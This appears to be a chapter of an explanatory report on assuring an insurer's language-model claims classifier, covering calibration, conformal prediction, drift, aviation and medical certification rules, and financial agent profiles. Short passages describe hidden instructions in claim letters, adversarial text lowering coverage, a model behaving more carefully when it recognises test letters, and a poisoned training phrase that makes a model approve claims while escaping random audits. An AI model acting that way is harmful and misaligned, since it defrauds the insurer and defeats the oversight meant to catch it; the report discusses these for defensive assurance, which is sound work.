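The newest models seem better calibrated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, while GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, was off by 0.1 points. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found that newer commercial models' judgements fit their stated confidence better.

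The insurer still can't assume that answers given with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. Sánchez found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98% on a chart-reading quiz, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Calibration also varies with the type of document. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) found that models were underconfident on drug labels and overconfident on radiology reports.

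Stated confidence also has a practical drawback, because models tend to give only a few round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% on the rest. Reaching 98% required rejecting 39.7%, because no confidence value allowed a cutoff in between. When Merdjanovska and colleagues weighted the possible digits by their token probabilities, rejecting 28.1% was enough to reach 98%.

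Many commercial services don't provide token probabilities, though, so the insurer may have no choice. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that when both scores are available, which one looks better can depend on how researchers set up the comparison. A third option is separate software that scores each field of a record without access to the model's internals. In *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction*, Goh and Mueller (2026) report that Cleanlab's software finds errors by Gemini 3 and GPT-5 more reliably than earlier methods, though Goh and Mueller both work for Cleanlab.

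Confidence can also rank answers well for one group of people and badly for another. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, Grimbly (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same exam questions in English and 16 African languages. The AUROC of their token probabilities was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its error rate in the African languages as low as in English, a model could answer only 7.6% of the questions on average. This share was low partly because the models got more of these questions wrong even before abstaining on any. Rescaling the confidence values did not help, because it leaves their order unchanged. If an insurer's model did as badly on letters in a second language, a single threshold would either let through more errors for those claimants or send nearly all of their letters to the adjusters.

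### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns an unreliable confidence score into a guarantee by returning a set of labels instead of one. The most common version, split conformal prediction, needs a batch of labelled cases that played no part in building the system. For an error target of 5%, the insurer would proceed like this:

1. Adjusters label 500 randomly chosen letters, the calibration set.
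2. For each letter, software computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the model gave the correct label. A high score means the correct label surprised the model.
3. Software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position ⌈(500 + 1) × 0.95⌉. Since 501 × 0.95 = 475.95, this is the 476th smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For each new letter, software returns every label whose score would be at most 0.85, meaning every label with a probability of at least 0.15.
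5. If the set contains exactly one label, the pipeline uses it. Otherwise the letter goes to an adjuster.

If the model gives "water" 0.97, the set is just "water". For the letter about a pipe that burst in a storm, it might give "water" 0.55 and "storm" 0.35. The set then contains both, and an adjuster decides between them.

The guarantee follows from a simple argument about ranks. Suppose the new letter comes from the same source as the 500 calibration letters, so that nothing about the order of the 501 letters matters. The score of its correct label is then equally likely to take any of the 501 ranks. The set contains the correct label whenever this score is among the 476 smallest, so

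$$\Pr(\text{correct label in the set}) \ge \frac{476}{501} \approx 95.01\%$$

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be calibrated, or even sensible. A bad model still meets the target, but its sets are larger and adjusters get more letters.

The 95% coverage is an average over every calibration set the insurer might have drawn. Coverage here means the share of label sets that contain the correct label, not the share of letters the model answers. With a single calibration set of 500 letters, long-run coverage is usually between 93% and 97%. An insurer that wants to be nearly certain of at least 95% coverage has to set a target slightly above 95%.

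The coverage guarantee is also an average over letters, so it doesn't hold for each one individually. The sets could miss the correct label on every theft claim and still meet the target if theft is rare. *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers* (2026) found that its conformal method often fell short of the target, especially for minority classes. The insurer could calibrate each label separately, but with 30 theft letters the threshold would be the highest of the 30 scores, so a single odd letter would determine it.

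The guarantee doesn't directly limit the error rate among the letters the pipeline handles alone, either. Out of 1,000 letters, about 50 may have sets that don't contain the correct label. If 700 sets contain a single label and all 50 misses are among them, 50 of the 700 automatic labels, or 7.1%, are wrong. The insurer can promise that at most about 5% of all letters automatically get a wrong label, but to limit the error rate among the automatic labels, it needs a method like the one Kotte tested.

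### Robots that ask for help

An early use of this method with language models was in robotics. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) consider a robot that is told to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one of them metal. They wanted the robot to ask which bowl the person meant, but not to ask about everything.

KnowNo has a language model write four possible next steps for a robot, and software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probabilities it gives the five letters are used as scores. If the conformal set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains more, the robot asks a person to choose. The calibration set had 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks.

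In an office kitchen, with a target success rate of 85%, a robot using KnowNo settled on the right plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities, the robot needed help in 81% of trials to reach the same success rate. Without help, it had the right plan in 62% of trials.

The guarantee also held with GPT-3.5, a worse model that tended to favour the last two options regardless of their content. KnowNo compensated by asking for help in 86% of cases.

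The argument about ranks fails for a task with several steps, because each action changes what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore treat the whole sequence as one case and score it by its worst step. When a robot arm sorted toy food, it planned correctly in 76% of 50 trials, against a target of 75%. But it asked for help at 58% of the steps, and at least once in 92% of the trials.

The guarantee covers the choice of action and assumes that the robot sees its surroundings correctly, can do what it plans, and gets honest answers. In the kitchen, the robot's plans met the 85% target, but it completed 76% of the tasks. Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the model to produce smaller sets and reports that its robots needed less help.

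### SCAPE and the cost of correction

The insurer's date and amount fields have too many possible values for a set of labels to be very useful. SCAPE, a method from the University of Toronto, avoids this problem by limiting the question to whether an extracted value is right or wrong.

*Relational Deep Dive* (Chao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns documents into database tables. An open-weight model extracts the values, and small classifiers use activations from different layers of the model to estimate the chance that each value is wrong. SCAPE, part of this system, groups calibration examples with similar patterns of estimates, ranks the groups by how well they separate true verdicts from false ones, and keeps just enough groups to reach the coverage target. Each new value then gets a conformal set that can contain "right", "wrong" or both. The system accepts a value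 only if its set contains "right" alone, and flags all others for correction, for instance by a person.

Chao and colleagues report that the system cuts extraction errors from up to 30% to below 1%. The 30% figure is the share of table rows with a mistake. Their detailed results, which are measured by individual cell, are a little less impressive. They also include SCAPE-Hyb, a version that accounts for disagreement between the classifiers.

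| Dataset | Correct cells, no correction | Correct cells, SCAPE | Correct cells, SCAPE-Hyb | Correct cells flagged needlessly, SCAPE-Hyb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider (text written from databases) | 93.8% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 4.5% |
| Bird (text written from databases) | 91.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 4.8% |
| Galois (company and football data) | 92.6% | 98.7% | 98.8% | 5.2% |
| FDA (medical device filings) | 90.8% | 98.8% | 98.3% | 4.9% |
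| CUAD (legal contracts) | 81.3% | 92.4% | 97.9% | 7.2% |

With SCAPE-Hyb at these default settings, 1–2% of the cells are still wrong. Stricter settings catch more errors but require people to review more extractions. On Spider, reviewing 9.2% of the extractions gave 97.5% accuracy, and reviewing 31% gave 99.8%. If the same rates held for the insurer's letters, adjusters would have to check about 3,700 of the 40,000 daily fields at the first setting and 12,400 at the second.

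Small improvements in cell accuracy can matter a lot to the table's users, because one wrong cell can spoil an average or a total. Only 11.6% of the Spider database queries returned exactly the right result without correction, compared with 98.8% with SCAPE-Hyb.

These measurements are better evidence for SCAPE than its coverage theorem. At the default setting, the theorem guarantees that the set contains the true verdict for at least 85% of values. But the calibration Chao and colleagues describe pools right and wrong values, and nearly 94% of the Spider cells were right from the start. A method that accepted every cell, including all the wrong ones, would therefore also meet the guarantee.

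The insurer could use SCAPE only with an open-weight model, because SCAPE needs the model's internal activations. The insurer would also have to label examples for each kind of extraction. Chao and colleagues used 50 examples to train the classifiers and 150 to calibrate them.

### When live cases differ from test cases

Every number so far depends on the live letters resembling the test letters. The binomial bound requires the test letters to be a random sample of the letters the claim covers. Conformal prediction requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the calibration and live cases together would not change their statistical pattern. Changes to the system can break exchangeability even if the letters stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) reports that coverage fell from 90% to 64% on average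 when only the decoding temperature or numerical precision differed between calibration and use.

The letters will also change over time. A hard winter brings more burst pipes, and a new policy brings claims nobody has seen before. The effect on coverage is difficult to predict. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply-chain classifiers through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. All eight faced the same change, but the loss of coverage ranged from under one percentage point to more than 70. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney disease models met a 90% coverage target on the original patient data, but all five fell below 30% on patients from another source. Neither paper used language models, but the argument about ranks applies to any classifier.

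Kotte calibrated language models on one dataset and tested them on another. They missed the 10% error target in 14 of 16 transfers, and a method that keeps adjusting the threshold as results come in did no better. A stricter monitor, which withheld every answer it could not certify, never missed the target. But it had to be given the correct answer for every case, so the insurer would have to pay an adjuster to read every letter.

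Hostile letters are a harder problem than drift, because attackers can keep trying until one wording works. A conformal guarantee does not protect against them. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (Hu and Su, 2026) found that misleading text placed around a question lowered coverage from 90% to 74%. The insurer has to rely on its payment limits against deliberate attacks.

A system can also behave differently because it is being tested. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised an emissions test and reduced the exhaust fumes only during the test. A language model that could tell test letters from real ones might be more careful with the test letters, and no number of clean results would reveal it. Performance can also differ without any intent to deceive, because test letters written by an engineer may be tidier than real ones and easier to classify.

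The insurer can largely solve this problem by testing on live letters. If it picks the letters to check at random after the model has answered them, the model can't treat them differently. Checking 30 of its 10,000 daily letters would take an adjuster five hours a day and produce 3,000 checked letters every 100 days, enough to support the 0.1% limit if none of them has a wrong label. The checks would also detect drift, though slowly. If the error rate jumped from 0.1% to 2%, the daily sample would contain a wrong label only about every other day, so the insurer might need about a week to be sure that something had changed.

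### Miles and letters

Vehicle safety rates use the same statistics, with miles instead of letters. If a fleet drove 270 million miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on its death rate would be about 3 ÷ 270 million, or 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so even this record would barely show that the fleet was safer than they are. Less serious crashes are much more common, so Waymo can already report a clear difference in injury crashes with the miles it has.

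Waymo's miles come from real service, where nobody selected the cases, and this is a big advantage over a set of test letters. Crashes are also hard to overlook, whereas a storm claim labelled as water looks like any other record until somebody reads the letter. The insurer's live audit also uses cases from real service, but the insurer has to pay adjusters to find the labelling errors.

But the insurer can collect evidence much faster than a carmaker can. With enough people, it can check 3,000 letters in a few weeks, and it can repeat the test whenever the model changes. A carmaker can't quickly drive another 270 million miles after each software update.

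Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers instead of promising a fixed crash rate. The insurer could do the same by asking a second adjuster to label the audited letters without seeing the answers from the first adjuster or the model. If the model is wrong on 0.5% of the letters and the second adjuster on 2%, the insurer has a good reason to use the model, even though it can't claim anywhere near one error in 100,000. It would have to compare them on each type of claim, as Waymo does for Phoenix and San Francisco, because a model that makes fewer errors than the adjusters on burst pipes may make more on theft.

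## Certification rules for narrow machine-learning components

The insurer can decide for itself whether one wrong label in 1,000 letters is acceptable, but makers of aircraft and medical devices need an authority to approve their products. Authorities and standards bodies have been writing rules for machine learning in such products, mostly for narrow components, such as a network that finds the runway in a camera image. The insurer's classifier, with its frozen prompt, single schema and six labels, does an equally narrow job. But the rules also cover training data, and the classifier's model was trained on a vast body of text that the insurer has never seen.

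### Learning assurance in aviation

Some of the most detailed rules come from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In ordinary aviation software, engineers can trace each part of a program to a requirement. They can't do this with a trained network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement. In Issue 02 of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (March 2024), EASA therefore proposes "learning assurance", which means showing that the developers found and corrected the errors in the learning process. The main steps are:

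1. The applicant writes down the component's requirements and its ODD, with a range for each parameter.
2. It collects and labels data, and splits them into separate sets for training, for choosing between models, and for the final test.
3. It trains the model and tests it on the last set.
4. It converts the model into the version that will run on the aircraft, and tests it again.
5. It checks that the data and the tests covered the whole ODD.

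The evidence needed for certification depends on the harm a failure could cause. Aviation standards grade components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. At first, EASA will accept models trained on labelled examples only at grade C or lower, and models trained on unlabelled data only at grade D. Language models learn mostly from unlabelled text, which suggests the stricter limit, but Issue 02 of EASA's guidance leaves them for later.

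The concept paper is guidance, and binding rules are still being developed. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal offers technical guidance in line with the requirements for high-risk systems in the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, and was open to public comment for three months. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and systems that act without a person present, and took comments until 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on its opening chapters, reports that the proposed issue extends the guidance to language models and cautiously allows ready-made ones, with strict limits on how critical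 their tasks can be.

EASA's list of possible uses extends beyond cockpits to capturing data from safety reports and classifying the risk they describe, which is close to what the insurer does with letters.

### Buying a model someone else trained

Issue 02 has special provisions for ready-made models, though they weren't written for language models. They are still the best available guide to how a language model might fare in certification, because the insurer also buys its model from a company that trained it for other purposes.

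The buyer first has to check that the model's intended behaviour, operational design domain (ODD) and performance suit the new job, and also needs adequate technical documentation. The buyer does not have to build a training set, so EASA's objectives for collecting and preparing data apply only to its test set. The supplier's documents can count as evidence for most objectives about the training itself. If those documents are insufficient, the objectives apply to the buyer in full.

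That last condition is the main obstacle. The objectives include showing that training is reproducible and that small changes in the training data would not have produced a very different model. An insurer can't retrain a large commercial language model to check this, so it can't meet these objectives if the supplier has published nothing on the subject.

Another provision requires the buyer to analyse the functions it doesn't use and prepare to deactivate them. For a language model bought to sort claims, these include writing sonnets, translating and giving tax advice. An output mask that permits only six labels stops the model from producing any of this. That is probably as close to deactivation as a language model can get, because its abilities share weights and can't simply be removed one at a time.

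But the mask acts only on the output, so the model can still follow instructions hidden in a letter. If it reasons in free text before answering, most of its other functions are active again during that reasoning.

### The requirements one by one

The table applies the main requirements to the insurer's classifier.

| Requirement | What structure contributes | Who holds the evidence | Can it be met if the training data are unknown? |
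|---|---|---|---|
| Defined operating domain | Fixes the outputs, and a closed form also fixes the inputs | Insurer | Yes for forms, only loosely for letters |
| Control over training data | Nothing | Supplier | No |
| Evidence of generalisation | Makes errors easy to count | Insurer | Yes, with a large enough test |
| Robustness | Rules out malformed answers | Insurer | Partly, by testing |
| Explainability | Can link an answer to a quotation | Insurer for users, supplier for engineers | Partly |
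| Configuration control | Gives the insurer a schema to freeze | Both | Not fully |
| Monitoring | Makes live answers easy to audit | Insurer | Yes |

EASA wants the operating domain described by a set of parameters with ranges, which can depend on each other. To check that a data set is complete, an applicant can divide the possible inputs into boxes, one for each combination of ranges, and count the examples in each box. This method applies directly to the online form with four menus, because each of its 288 combinations is a box. EASA also asks for tests that cover all pairs of parameters. The four menus have 124 pairs of values, such as "water" with "kitchen", and 48 well-chosen forms cover them all.

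A letter has no fixed fields. The insurer can measure its length, language and scan quality, but can't reliably tell from these whether it describes a burst pipe or a damaged cargo ship. EASA acknowledges that some parameters must be defined by meaning, particularly in computer vision, and expects experts to review them. Adjusters could review such parameters for letters, though two adjusters might disagree about which letters the domain includes.

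The applicant must know how people labelled the training data and whether the data represent the operational design domain (ODD). It must also be able to trace each data set back to its source and reproduce every step in between. The insurer can do none of this for a language model trained on a large part of the public internet. A schema doesn't help, because it constrains only the model's answers.

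The insurer can at least meet the related requirement that test data be independent of the training data, because a letter that arrived last week can't have been in the training set of a model released last year. A private archive of recent letters therefore has an advantage over public benchmarks, whose questions may have leaked into the training text.

**Generalisation.** EASA asks for a limit on the gap between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in use. One classical way to calculate this limit uses the VC dimension, *d*, which measures how flexible a family of models is. It is the largest number of examples that the family can divide into two classes in every possible way. With *n* training examples and a probability of at least 1 − *δ*, the gap *G* satisfies

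$$G < \sqrt{\frac{d\,\ln(2n/d) + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

A very simple classifier might separate theft claims from all others by weighing about 1,000 words, which makes *d* about 1,000. With 100,000 training letters and a *δ* of 5%, the formula limits the gap to 23 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful to the insurer. Lowering that limit to one point would take about 124 million letters, or 34 years of post.

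For a model with billions of parameters, the result is far worse. EASA acknowledges that these limits are often too loose for neural networks and instead accepts limits calculated from a large test set, which don't depend on the model's complexity. The insurer's test of 3,000 letters without an error is evidence of this kind. For modest error rates, generalisation may be one of the easier requirements for a language model to meet.

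The applicant has to test robustness on normal cases, unusual cases within the operational design domain (ODD), inputs from outside it, and inputs designed to cause errors. For letters, the tests could include spelling mistakes, poor scans, complaints about premiums and hidden instructions. According to EASA, mathematical proofs of robustness currently work only in a small neighbourhood around individual inputs, so even the maker of a runway detector has to rely heavily on tests.

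The insurer can run all of these tests without knowing the training data, but it will have trouble deciding when it has tested enough. There is no obvious limit to the number of ways to reword a letter, whereas the noise and blur in a camera image can be measured.

Under EASA's approach to explainability, a user needs enough information, at the right moment, to understand how the system reached its result. Engineers, investigators and authorities need a much more detailed view of how the model works, for example to find its limits and any unwanted bias.

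For an adjuster, a label with a quotation from the letter that supports it may be enough. For the second group, a buyer can again use the supplier's documents. If those are inadequate, the buyer has to find another method, which is difficult when a hosted service provides neither the model's weights nor its activations.

For configuration control, EASA requires version numbers, controlled changes, reproducibility, and an archive of the model, the data sets and the tools that processed the data. The insurer can archive its prompt, schema, settings and test letters, along with the weights if the model is open-weight. The supplier of a hosted model can retire the version the insurer tested, and the insurer can't restore it.

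EASA also wants the applicant to assess the differences between the hardware used for training and testing. Graphics processors, which run most language models, need their own guidance because the order of their operations can vary. The assessment would be harder still for a hosted model, because its shared servers add further variation.

**Monitoring.** A component must detect inputs outside its ODD, and the operator must record data and watch for declining performance. The insurer's daily audit of randomly chosen letters meets the operator's requirement without help from the supplier. The component relies on a gate to detect unsuitable letters, but no gate catches all of them.

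EASA will not yet accept components that continue learning in use. A frozen language model meets this one condition automatically because its weights are fixed.

### Standards bodies, medical devices and the AI Act

EASA expects industry standards to supply much of the detail. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, is working on one, known as ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. It is a process standard that covers how developers specify, train and verify a component. The committee was still writing it when EASA published Issue 02, and several of the methods for showing compliance depended on the finished standard.

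The comparable document for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the existing safety standards for vehicle electronics to components that use AI. It doesn't specifically address language models. Developers following it derive safety requirements for a particular vehicle function, then derive data requirements from those, an approach that suits a pedestrian detector much better than a general-purpose model.

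The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges medical software by its intended use. It therefore doesn't exclude language models as a type, but it would authorise a particular device for a particular purpose, not the model in general. This fits Khlaaf's argument for assessing applications. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices asks makers to describe their training and test data, report performance for different patient groups, and explain how they will monitor the device.

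The FDA can also approve changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the maker lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

Under similar rules, an insurer could describe in advance a yearly update of its examples, on the condition that the new version makes no more errors than the old one on 3,000 new letters. Replacing the language model with the supplier's next one would fit these rules less well, because neither the insurer nor the supplier can say beforehand how the new model's answers will differ.

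The EU's AI Act applies to language models as well as narrower systems. For uses it classes as high-risk, it requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The maker must also state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, which comes close to requiring a competence claim by law. The high-risk list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but not household claims, so the insurer's pipeline would probably fall outside these duties.

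As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply most high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 and those for AI in already regulated products from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. For aviation, the Act instead leaves it to EASA to put the requirements into aviation rules, and NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first step.

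The Act also requires companies that sell general-purpose models to give documentation to the businesses that build on them and to publish a summary of what they used for training. This is more than many suppliers used to provide, but a summary is much less than EASA requires of applicants, who must trace every data set to its source.

### Judging the result or the process

Certification rules for narrow machine-learning components combine performance evidence, which shows how well the finished component does its job, with process evidence, which shows how people built it. Developers can provide plenty of performance evidence for a language model but little process evidence, so its chances of certification depend on whether process evidence is necessary.

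The best argument for relying on performance alone starts from the insurer's test, in which 3,000 letters without an error support an error rate below 0.1%. That calculation holds whether the model was trained on carefully documented data or on stolen novels. Aviation needs evidence about the development process because it requires failure rates too low to test for in a lifetime. An insurer that needs a rate below one error in 1,000 can measure it directly and so, on this argument, doesn't need indirect evidence from the process.

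Process evidence can also be less informative than it looks. Even a complete list of the documents a language model learned from wouldn't let an engineer predict how it will label a claim for a pipe that burst in a storm. Similarly, companies that hire insurance adjusters test their work and check their qualifications without asking for a list of every book they have read.

The best argument against relying on a random test is that it will almost certainly miss some faults. Suppose an attacker plants text in the training data that teaches the model to approve any letter containing a particular odd phrase. If the phrase occurs by chance in one letter in a million, a test of 3,000 letters has about a 0.3% chance of including it. The statistical limit would still be correct for ordinary letters, but it would not apply to the attacker's letters, which would all contain the phrase.

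A controlled data set makes data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, harder, and an investigator could search the data set after an attack. EASA has separate objectives for data poisoning. More generally, EASA (2026) wrote in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

Process evidence also helps when conditions change. A developer who knows that the training data contained no letters about frozen pipes can predict labeling errors before a hard winter. The insurer's audit would reveal them only after some wrong labels had reached claimants.

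Which argument is stronger depends on the application. With a limit of $200 per payment and $120,000 a day, the insurer can afford the losses a planted phrase might still cause, so it has a good case for relying on performance. A component that helps to land an aircraft has no equivalent of a spending limit. EASA's framework allows some compromise by including extra safeguards for models that nobody can fully explain, but it still requires the evidence about data and training.

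### Training a small classifier on a large model's labels

A developer could try to avoid the problem by using the language model only during development. For example, the model labels 50,000 old letters, the insurer trains a small classifier on them, and only the classifier handles new claims. The insurer then applies for approval of the classifier, whose training data it owns.

Much of this fits EASA's rules well. Issue 02 permits automated labelling, as long as the labels meet the applicant's written quality requirements. The insurer can archive the letters, the labelling prompt, the labels and the finished classifier, so the labels remain available if the supplier later retires the large model. The small classifier can only assign probabilities to six labels, so it has no unused functions to deactivate, although hostile wording could still shift those probabilities.

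The unknown training data still have some influence because they shaped the labels. Under EASA's position on AI tools, a tool may not need its own approval, known as qualification, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a safety-related activity relies on the output without such a check, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk.

Applied to labelling, this would require the insurer either to have adjusters check all 50,000 labels or to qualify the large model as a tool. Checking every label, at ten minutes a letter, would take about 8,300 hours and remove most of the reason for using a language model. Qualifying the model would bring back the questions about its training. Checking a random sample would take much less time, but it is not full verification. The final test of the small classifier arguably catches bad labels indirectly, and an authority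 might accept that for a component with little potential for harm.

The small classifier is more likely to inherit the large model's systematic mistakes than its random ones. If the large model mislabels letters at random, the mistakes partly cancel out in training, and the small classifier can end up more accurate than the large model. But if the large model labels every letter about a pipe that burst in a storm as a storm claim, the small classifier will learn to do the same.

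The insurer therefore can't use the large model's labels for the final test. Suppose the large model is wrong on 3% of letters and the small classifier disagrees with it on 1%. If *e* is the large model's error rate and *g* the rate of disagreement, the small classifier's true error rate lies in the range

$$|e - g| \le \text{error rate} \le e + g$$

The error rate is between 2% and 4%, even though a test against the large model's labels would show 99% accuracy, so adjusters have to label the test letters themselves.

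Most good small classifiers also start from a pretrained model, which complicates certification. RoBERTa, for example, learned from a large collection of general text before anyone trained it to sort requests. EASA calls this transfer learning and applies nearly all its objectives for data and training to the later stage. The buyer also has to analyse the original model's functions and deactivate those it doesn't need. A classifier trained from scratch on the insurer's letters would avoid this complication, but would probably handle unusual wording less well.

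The method is a partial solution. The insurer can freeze, archive and retrain the component, and an unknown influence becomes a list of labels that people can inspect. The method works best for the claim type, since a small classifier can't easily work out a date from "the weekend before last". It also needs training examples of letters that are not claims, or it will label those too.

### Reliability profiles for financial agents

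Banks already use language models that take actions, but they have no certification scheme like EASA's. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from September 2026, that BNY has more than 125 AI applications in use on its internal platform and that agents at DBS draft credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. SR 26-2, the US banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing the risks of models, excludes generative AI and agents. Customers and supervisors therefore depend largely on each bank's own description of what its agents do.

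Hsu and colleagues propose a voluntary document, the Agent Reliability Profile, that describes one deployed agent. They borrow the ODD from cars, but argue that an agent can do so many more things than a car that the conditions of use aren't enough. A Profile has three further parts: how independently the agent acts, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls surround it. They write this scope as

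$$S(D) = (T,\ O,\ A^{+},\ A^{-},\ C)$$

where *D* is the deployment, *T* the level of autonomy, *O* the ODD, *A*⁺ and *A*⁻ the permitted and prohibited actions, and *C* the controls. The insurer could fill it in like this:

| Part of the Profile | The insurer's pipeline |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | T3, the fourth of five levels: it handles the task alone and asks for help in defined cases |
| ODD | Letters about household claims from the insurer's own policyholders |
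| Permitted actions | Read letters, route them to adjusters, request documents, pay up to $200 |
| Prohibited actions | Everything else, such as changing access rights or creating other agents |
| Controls | The validator, the payment check, the running totals and the daily cap |

Each entry can be tested. The claim about actions is false if the agent's login allows a prohibited action, even if the agent has never tried it. The claim about controls is false if the daily cap is documented but missing from the running software.

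The Profile also contains pass-or-fail conditions, called floors, that a good average can't offset. If the pipeline paid $300 without approval even once in testing, the insurer could not issue the Profile, however accurate the labels were. A floor for construction zones would have been a useful addition to Waymo's average.

The level of autonomy depends on how people actually behave. Suppose the insurer requires an adjuster to approve every payment, which would lower the level to T2. If the approval log shows that adjusters accept everything within two seconds, Hsu and colleagues would still classify the pipeline as T3. They suggest secretly inserting harmless but incorrect proposals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. Software would intercept these proposals before they take effect.

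A Profile can have one of three levels of assurance. At Level 1, the company compiles its own documents and settings, and nobody runs the agent. At Level 2, the company tests the agent in its own environment. At Level 3, a qualified independent assessor runs the tests. The insurer should give a vendor's Level 1 Profile little weight as evidence of performance, since it is essentially a signed description. A Profile applies to only one deployment, so the vendor's tests can support the insurer's Profile but not replace it.

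Unlike EASA's rules, this scheme does not require evidence about how the model was trained. It records the model's name and version, treats the model as one part of the deployment, and focuses on testing and containment. A bank can therefore obtain a Profile for an agent based on a hosted language model whose training data is unknown. However, the Profile offers little protection against the planted phrase beyond the limits on what the agent can do.

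The ODD is also looser than the one for a self-parking car. Hsu and colleagues collected 52 possible uses in nine areas of finance, including insurance, and described each context by features such as the data, the customers, the country and the cost of failure. These features help two companies describe similar agents in the same words, but they don't include a measurable limit that software can check. The agent is supposed to recognise a request outside its domain and then stop, refuse or hand it over. The tests have to measure whether it does so, and the insurer would have to include the letter about the cargo ship in them.

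A Profile expires after a stated period. It would normally become void sooner if there were a new kind of claim, a more consequential action, the removal of a critical control, or a new model version that could alter the tested behaviour. The supplier of a hosted model largely decides when the version changes. If it retires the tested version at a month's notice and the insurer can't repeat its tests in that time, the insurer's adjusters will have to read the letters themselves.
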